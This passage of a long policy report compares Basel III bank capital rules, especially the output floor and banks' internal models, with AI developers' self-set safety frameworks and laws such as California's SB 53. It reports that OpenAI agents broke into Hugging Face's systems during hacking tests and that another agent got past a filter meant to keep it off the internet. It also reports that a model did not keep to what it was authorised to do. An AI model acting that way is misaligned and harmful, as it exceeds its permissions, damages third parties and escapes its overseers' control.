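In situation B the shareholders gain from a bad project because lenders would bear much of the loss. In situation C the bank has more valuable assets to lose, so the shareholders would rather not invest.

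The bank can build a precise model, which identifies the situation, or a crude one, which only separates A from the rest. If the regulator inspects every model and the bank builds the precise one, the regulator will allow the project only in D. The shareholders then gain 0.15 on average. If the bank builds only the crude model, the regulator will allow the project in B, C and D, because it is profitable on average across the three. The shareholders gain 0.185, so the bank builds only the crude model. The overall profit is 0.05.

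If the regulator agrees to inspect only the crude model, the bank builds both and uses the precise one to avoid investing in C, which doubles the overall profit to 0.10. But if the bank owes only $0.80, it builds the precise model even under full inspection, and the overall profit is 0.15. The right amount of inspection therefore depends on how much the bank owes.

The example is about permission to invest, not capital ratios, and it leaves out the errors that inspectors find and correct. But it suggests an advantage of rules such as the output floor. The standardised figure does not depend on the bank's private models, so the bank has no reason to keep those models crude.

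### Simple rules against risk-sensitive ones

Some critics wanted to go much further than the floor. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that regulators had answered a complex financial system with equally complex rules, which grew from 30 pages in Basel I to 616 in Basel III. They said a simple rule can work better than a complicated one when nobody knows the true probabilities, because a complicated model may fit past data closely and still predict badly. In their sample of about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio at the end of 2006 was better than the risk-based ratio at distinguishing banks that survived the crisis from those that did not.

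That comparison is useful evidence, but many of those banks faced no leverage requirement in 2006. Goodhart's warning about measures that become targets applies to simple ratios as well as models. Once regulators rely on the leverage ratio, banks have more reason to replace safe assets with risky ones, and the ratio may predict failures less well.

Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), were more concerned with the amount of capital. They proposed that banks fund 20% to 30% of their assets with equity, and criticised risk weights as open to manipulation. A bank with 200 of assets would need 40 to 60 of equity, compared with the 6 that a 3% leverage ratio requires. Shareholders would then bear almost any loss, and an error in measuring risk would matter much less. Admati and Hellwig also rejected the view behind Colliard's assumption of fixed equity, that higher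 requirements must reduce lending. They argued that banks can raise equity by keeping profits or issuing shares.

Other supervisors defended risk sensitivity. Colliard notes that Sabine Lautenschläger, a former vice-president of the Bundesbank, was more sceptical of leverage ratios and similar tools. The main objection to the output floor is that, once it takes effect at a bank, it penalises safe loans. For example, a bank might make a 2.5-year loan of 100 to each of two companies without an external credit rating, with an LGD of 45% on each loan.

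| Company | Capital by the internal model | Capital when the floor applies |
|---|---|---|
| PD of 0.1% | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| PD of 5% | 12.0 | 5.8 |

The standardised weight is 100% for both companies, so either loan adds 72.5 to the RWA of a bank at the floor. This recreates the problem Greenspan described in Basel I, whose flat charge encouraged banks to keep shaky loans and get rid of sound ones.

This has a limit. Each 1 of loans to the shaky company adds about 1.5 to the bank's modelled RWA but only 0.725 to the floor. The bank in the first example, with modelled RWA of 60 and a floor of 72.5, could lend about 16 to such companies before its modelled RWA caught up with the floor. That is a lot of risky lending for a bank with 9 of capital. After that point, its own model would set the requirement again, and the next shaky loan would need the full 12% in capital.

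The other common objection is that a bank at the floor gets no reward for improving its models. Better models would not lower its capital requirement, and neither would understating PDs, so the floor removes the motive for the bias found in Germany. The bank still needs good estimates to decide whom to lend to and what to charge. But it might save money by neglecting the models it maintains only for regulators.

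Estimates of the effect differ widely by region. The Basel Committee aimed not to raise overall requirements significantly, and the day after the agreement the Dutch bank ING judged the package somewhat less harsh than banks had feared. In 2019 the EBA estimated that full adoption would raise EU banks' minimum requirement by about 24% and leave them roughly €135 billion short of capital, with the output floor the largest single cause. The estimate came before the EU softened the rules and assumed that banks would not change their business in response.

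### Adoption in the EU and the UK

The floor was originally due to start at 50% in January 2022 and reach 72.5% in January 2027. The Committee postponed both dates by a year during the COVID-19 pandemic. The EU started later still, in January 2025. The table applies the EU's schedule to the bank in the first example.

| Year | Floor | RWA the bank must use | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 60 | 15.0% |
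| 2026 | 55% | 60 | 15.0% |
| 2027 | 60% | 60 | 15.0% |
| 2028 | 65% | 65 | 13.8% |
| 2029 | 70% | 70 | 12.9% |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5 | 12.4% |

In December 2026 the floor still has no effect on a bank whose models cut its risk-weighted assets by 40%. It will take several more years to learn how banks behave when the floor affects them.

The EU also made temporary exceptions. Under one, until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may give a company without an external rating a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank estimates the company's PD at no more than 0.5%. This answers the objection about safe loans, since most European companies have no rating. But it makes the floor depend partly on the estimates it is supposed to guard against. A bank that lowers its PD estimate from 0.6% to 0.5% reduces the loan's contribution to the floor by 35%.

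New rules for trading risk were due to take effect with the rest of the EU package. The European Commission postponed them twice, to January 2027, because it did not want EU banks to face them before their American competitors did.

After several postponements, the UK set 1 January 2027 as its start date. It planned to reach the full 72.5% in 2030, like the EU. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, announced the last general delay in January 2025, it cited competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about American plans. It later proposed another year's delay for the new trading models.

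### The American proposal of March 2026

The United States already had a stricter floor. Under the Collins Amendment, part of a 2010 law, the largest banks calculate their capital ratios using both a standardised approach and their own models, and the lower ratio counts. This is in effect a 100% floor, although the standardised approach leaves out some risks that the models cover.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators proposed to replace the two calculations with one. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), banks would calculate operational risk from their income and expenses. Requirements for loans would depend on standard factors, such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home, but banks' own credit assessments of the companies they lend to would still affect the requirement. For trading, banks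 could choose between a standardised method and internal models.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former head of supervision, voted against the plan. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) objected that the trading rules had no output floor and would instead use the standardised figure as a cap. If the standardised figure for a bank's trading risk was 100 and its model gave 40, the bank could use 40. If the model gave 130, it could use 100.

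The cap is probably more important than the missing floor. Basel III's floor applies to a bank's total RWA, and under the American plan most of that total would come from standardised methods. Suppose a bank has 900 of RWA from loans and operational risk. Its trading positions add 100 under the standardised method but only 40 under its own model. Its total is 940, far above the floor of 725. If the model cuts trading RWA by 60%, the floor has no effect until trading makes up nearly half of the bank's standardised RWA. Few banks trade that much, but the floor would give some protection against those that do.

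Barr counted more than 20 material ways in which the proposal was weaker than Basel III. For example, the proposal would give all securitisations a lower capital charge that Basel III reserves for those that meet certain standards of structure and transparency. It would also reduce the extra capital required for risks that a bank has too little market data to model reliably.

Federal Reserve staff estimated how the rule changes, including a proposed change to the surcharge for the largest banks, would together affect common equity requirements.

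| Banks | Capital proposals alone | With planned changes to stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| Other large banks | −3.0% | −5.2% |
| Smaller banks | −7.8% | No separate figure |

Barr also included the effect of an earlier cut in the leverage requirement for the eight largest banks. He said the changes together would lower these banks' requirement for tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure, by 6.0%, or $60 billion. In a later speech he said the eight hold around 60% of the banking sector's assets.

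The staff replied that banks had plenty of capital and that requirements would remain at least as strict as before the pandemic. They expected the chance of bank failures and wider crises to rise by an "immaterial" amount. They also said the proposal, despite its departures from the agreement, was stricter overall than the Basel standard. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that excessive requirements on low-risk business had pushed lending from banks to companies outside the banking system. In *Courting Crisis*, a joint commentary, Kress and others (2026) sided with Barr and said the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

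The board voted 6–1 to invite public comment, and the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's board was unanimous. The plan would lower capital requirements, which two earlier plans would have raised. Banking Dive reports that requirements for the biggest banks would have risen 19% under the first plan, which Barr promoted in 2023, and 9% under the second. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives 16% for the first, but that figure covers all affected bank holding companies.

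Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sued over the new proposal and accused Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to influence it. In November the Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

The Federal Reserve had not issued a final rule by 1 December 2026. That day, Bowman told Congress that she expected a vote before the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

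### Competition between countries

Bargaining between countries shaped the floor from the beginning. The Basel Committee had consulted on setting it between 60% and 90%. *Topic Own funds Basel III global framework*, from the 2017 annual report of the German regulator BaFin, describes difficult negotiations in which the floor's level was settled last. BaFin says the compromise included many German positions.

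The same percentage affected European banks much more than American ones. European banks keep many low-risk mortgages on their books and lend to many companies without credit ratings, so their models often give much lower figures than the standardised approach. American banks sell many of their mortgages and were already subject to the Collins Amendment. European governments therefore had more reason to resist a high floor. American regulators supported the 2017 agreement at the time, according to Davis Polk (2017), and could do so at less cost to their own banks.

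Colliard's published paper gives a reason why a common floor may be useful even if national supervisors are competent. A national supervisor may prefer a lower capital requirement than an international body would set. If it cannot change the official rule, it can achieve much the same result by tolerating biased models. An output floor limits how far this leniency can lower banks' capital requirements.

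Barr feared that the American proposal could start a "race to the bottom", with other countries dropping the floor. The delays in Europe show that regulators there respond to American decisions. But the proposal would also stop American banks from using internal models for loans, which Basel III allows, so a country that copied all of it would restrict its banks' loan models more than Basel III does. The greater danger is that countries copy only the parts that lower requirements, dropping the floor that limits internal models while still allowing those models for loans.

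## AI developers' own capability thresholds and safeguards

Under Basel II, a bank estimated how likely its borrowers were to default, while the regulator supplied the formula and had to approve the bank's model. AI developers themselves set the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, test their models against them, judge the results and choose the safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks. Some have accepted costly delays because of their own safety judgements, but they have also relaxed rules that were about to restrict them.

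### How a safety framework works

A framework links each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers the company's Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

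Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections called ASL-3 for such models. These include classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for people who report "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the safeguards. They also include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with a "High" capability in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

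| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version found | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who defines the threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| Who runs the tests | Its own staff, with some outside testers | Its own staff, with some outside testers | Its own staff, with outside parties where Google thinks it appropriate |
| Who judges the result | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
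| Who picks the safeguards | Anthropic's staff, with approval from the same two officers | The company's leaders, advised by the same group | Google's staff, with approval from the internal body |
| Who may amend the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's leaders, advised by the same group | Google |

OpenAI's board can review and reverse its leaders' decisions. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, can demand an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's board and the Trust must also both approve if the company's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

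Google cannot release a model broadly until an internal body has approved a written argument that the model is safe enough, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the April changes but called the new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement.

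OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

### From definition to decision: AI that speeds up AI research

A model that can do AI research could help to build a stronger one, which could do the same in turn, leaving people less time to check each new model. Anthropic's policy counts this threshold as crossed in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires two things:

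- AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, or Anthropic expects it to.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its computing power each year and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not double the pace, because progress also depends on factors such as computing power.

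A developer can measure part of this by plotting its models' test scores over time and checking whether the line gets steeper. METR did so in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave it 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the scores included three unreleased models and began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the central estimate as about 1.9 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On the scale of the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.9 means a 65-fold gain in a year, and the threshold of 81-fold is well within the range of 17-fold to 729-fold.

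The cause of the acceleration is harder to measure than its pace. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Whether the threshold has been met can then depend on a few words. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. This passes the policy's test, since automation is a substantial cause, but AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety-testing document released with the model, reported no sustained "AI-attributable 2×" acceleration. On a strict reading of that phrase, 1.8 times would fall short.

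Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, as did two filings for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Had Anthropic crossed the threshold? |
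|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | No |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling due to AI |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | Not yet, but it "may imminently" do so |
| 5 November | METR's review of the Risk Report | Plausibly yes, with the models it had in mid-July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not with this model, though the assessment was "uncertain" |
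| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Yes, based on the models it expected to build |

Zinner notes that the last two entries can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. METR's estimate also included an unreleased model more advanced than Mythos 5.2. Even so, Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought that, given METR's findings, no one could be confident that the threshold hadn't been crossed. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy the same way and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

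Since July, the policy has counted an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could have made its decision before November. It could also have waited for a clearer doubling in the data, but did not. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Companies can be sued if a prospectus misleads investors, which may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose the risk.

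Anthropic had also kept changing the definition. It introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, reworded it in the new policy of February 2026 and clarified it in April. On 8 July, a week before the date at which METR judged the models, Anthropic excluded cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress level. That made the threshold harder to cross, but probably did not change the August verdict, because METR found that overall progress had sped up. Anthropic explained that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

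Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to measures that include logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks for harmful tendencies in its models, and research into security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

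Anthropic also grades its own progress on these measures. One goal was to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company had compared its automated system with the reward programme for jailbreaks of its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

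### Weapons tests without a pass mark

The higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, leaves even more to judgement. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave people research tasks on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card:

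- 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for the work that people did with Opus 5.5.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem.

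Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion, "with some uncertainty", about the earlier Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but asked what higher number would have changed it.

A bank whose losses exceeded its VaR five times in a year knew that its capital multiplier was likely to rise. Anthropic, by contrast, has not published a score at which CB-2 applies. If it had set one in advance, say 5 out of 10 for feasibility, outsiders could have checked its decision, but a score on a bacteriophage task might be a poor measure of weapons risk. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in 2024 partly because of this problem, arguing that they could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early.

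### When the standards moved

The 2024 revision followed some small breaches. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had completed one round of tests three days late, left some basic prompting techniques out of other tests, and in one area failed to design its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The new policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody yet knew how to predict the margin reliably. These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic loosened both rules after failing to meet them.

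In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a policy that it may lower its safety requirements in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk to everyone and reduces the harm that OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. For example, if a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a known pathogen, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model prevents much less harm.

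The argument is sound but incomplete, and the conditions limit how OpenAI can use it. However, OpenAI itself judges whether those conditions are met. If two developers have such a clause and each misjudges the other's safeguards, both can end up with weaker protection than either wanted.

The same update changed the rule for releasing models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. That rating took safeguards into account, so the promise did not rule out very capable models. Some experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories, while others worried about the changes. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing, since the old Critical level for persuasion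 described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

A month later Anthropic narrowed its security standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, let the company release a model that had passed certain thresholds if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place, including protection against theft of the model's weights. Until 14 May, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats the safeguards had to address. From that date it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

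Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting dangerous help from an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak that anyone could copy was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the model. This is a reasonable account of the risk, but Anthropic could have given the same reasons when it wrote the standard. It is unclear from the changelog whether Anthropic could have met the earlier version in time. Unlike JPMorgan in 2012, Anthropic announced the change when it made it, so critics did not need a leak or an investigation to discover it.

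The largest change came with version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The new version dropped this general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

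It gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one careful developer stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept three narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do.

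| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
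| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first situation will rarely arise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom be sure that nobody was about to catch up. The second requires all the competitors to be careful already, so one careless company releases Anthropic from the commitment. Every developer can use the same reasoning, and if they all do, nobody will stop first. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but its managers at the time would decide whether to do so.

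### When self-assessment was costly

Some safety decisions did hold developers back. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first time it had placed a model at that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The version OpenAI began releasing two days later refused advanced hacking requests. The rating therefore delayed OpenAI somewhat and removed some useful features from the model, but did not keep it off the market.

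OpenAI also stopped parts of its training. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools.

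Soon afterwards OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do, according to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model. The training pauses are weaker evidence for thresholds, because OpenAI imposed them after failing to prevent something agents did.

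Anthropic accepted a delay without such an incident. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that in November the company postponed the first stage of training its next model until January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no actual or suspected security breach had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights and do more work on its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. A delay of at least six weeks matters when rivals are only months apart, though nobody outside the company can tell how far ahead it would otherwise have been.

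Amodei lists other costly choices, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost the company a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

### The case for developers setting thresholds

Greenspan thought regulators who ignored banks' own data would be worse at measuring risk than the banks. This applies more strongly to AI, because much of the evidence concerns models that nobody outside the company has used. METR could see how fast progress was accelerating only because Anthropic shared the scores of unreleased models. With only public models to go on, a sceptic could still have argued that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. Developers also know how they trained a model and which prompting techniques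 bring out its abilities, and a test without those techniques can make a dangerous model look safe.

Another argument for self-set thresholds is that developers can revise them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in 2024 it had stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance because the best tests changed too often. If a regulator had written the February wording of the AI research threshold into a rule, it might have needed months of consultation to fix it. In the meantime, developers would have had to apply a definition that Anthropic itself considered unclear.

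The strongest argument for letting AI developers set their own thresholds and safeguards is that the science is immature. A bank can compare 250 daily VaR estimates a year with its actual results, but AI developers have no similar record of AI-assisted catastrophes to compare with a model's test scores. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls that future models would need, but Anthropic found the lists too rigid. A fixed legal standard could have locked in the wrong controls.

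Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can lead others to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic recruits someone because of a responsible practice, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then often become interested in the practice. His evidence is mostly his own experience, but the spread of safety frameworks to a dozen developers is consistent with his claim.

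These arguments support giving developers a large part in the work much more than they support giving them the final decision. A regulator could use a developer's data and tests and still decide for itself whether the model had crossed the threshold, much as the ECB used banks' data and code when it corrected their models. Even if a developer knows more about its model than anyone else, it may not be the best judge of how much risk the public should bear.

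### The case against

The developer has a commercial interest in the decision it makes. If Anthropic's chief executive finds that a model has crossed a threshold, his company may have to spend more on security, restrict a product or delay the next one. The policy has no numerical limit to hold him to at CB-2, and for the AI research threshold, measurements of the pace of research can fall on either side of the line. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it did not rely only on that judgement but also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for more capable models.

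Mowshowitz describes the usual process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He thinks this leads to good decisions most of the time, but he worries that if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, and the company compares it mainly with that one, no single step may look large enough to count as crossing the threshold.

Outside reviewers can help, but so far developers have set the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, relying only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),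 and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. The second reason is a real safety concern. It justifies keeping the evidence from the public, but not from a government inspector bound to secrecy.

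Other critics object that a developer can rewrite its promises. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the abandoned commitment to pause among the Anthropic actions he thought conflicted with its stated concern about safety. He also complained that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance had no binding rules on models used inside the company. That gap matters especially for AI research, because an unreleased model can still speed up the development of its successor.

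None of this shows that developers systematically understate their models' abilities, in the way that the evidence on German banks' loans shows banks understating risk. There are too few decisions to compare, and few outsiders have seen the data behind them. In the best-documented disagreement, METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its AI research threshold by July, months before the company said so, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

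Anthropic's own policy says the best solution would probably be for third parties, rather than developers themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In November 2026 Amodei went further and called for regulators with the power to block the release, training or internal use of models that pose unacceptable risks.

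## Laws and audits that rest on developers' own frameworks

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's code of practice has much the same effect. All four let the developer decide how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards apply and, largely, what those safeguards are.

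### What the laws fix and what they leave open

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors.

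The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. But the law sets no test score or level of ability at which this risk begins.

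Suppose developer A promises strong safeguards once its model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon, while developer B promises them only once its model can replace a world-leading specialist. Both then release models without these safeguards that can help the graduate but not replace a specialist. A has broken its framework and therefore the law, while B has broken neither, although its model is just as dangerous. A developer that expects strict enforcement therefore has a reason to promise less.

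SB 53 also allows developers to change their promises, as long as they publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law would have allowed Anthropic to narrow its security standard as it did in May 2025, and apparently to publish the change as late as about three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.

New York's RAISE Act uses most of the same wording. The state's governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office may write rules that require further reports from developers, but the act gives it no power to set developers' thresholds.

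The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs it defines its own risk tiers and decides which level is acceptable, but must examine four risks named in the code: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework in April 2025, but by signing the code it took on a duty to assess a closely related risk.

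| | Status in December 2026 | Highest penalty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers must file ownership and contact details from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Required every year |
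| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not required by the act; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The Illinois penalties come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A local news report, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, gives the same $3 million maximum.

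For a company with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. For the smallest company subject to SB 53's framework duty, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California also lets certain employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

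There is a good case for building a law on developers' own frameworks. California's legislature wanted SB 53 to keep up with a fast-moving field without burdening smaller companies. Developers had already written frameworks voluntarily, so the state could make existing promises enforceable without first settling which tests are reliable. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, which makes it riskier to publish a strict policy and quietly ignore it.

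### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company said in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity, its first launch at that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

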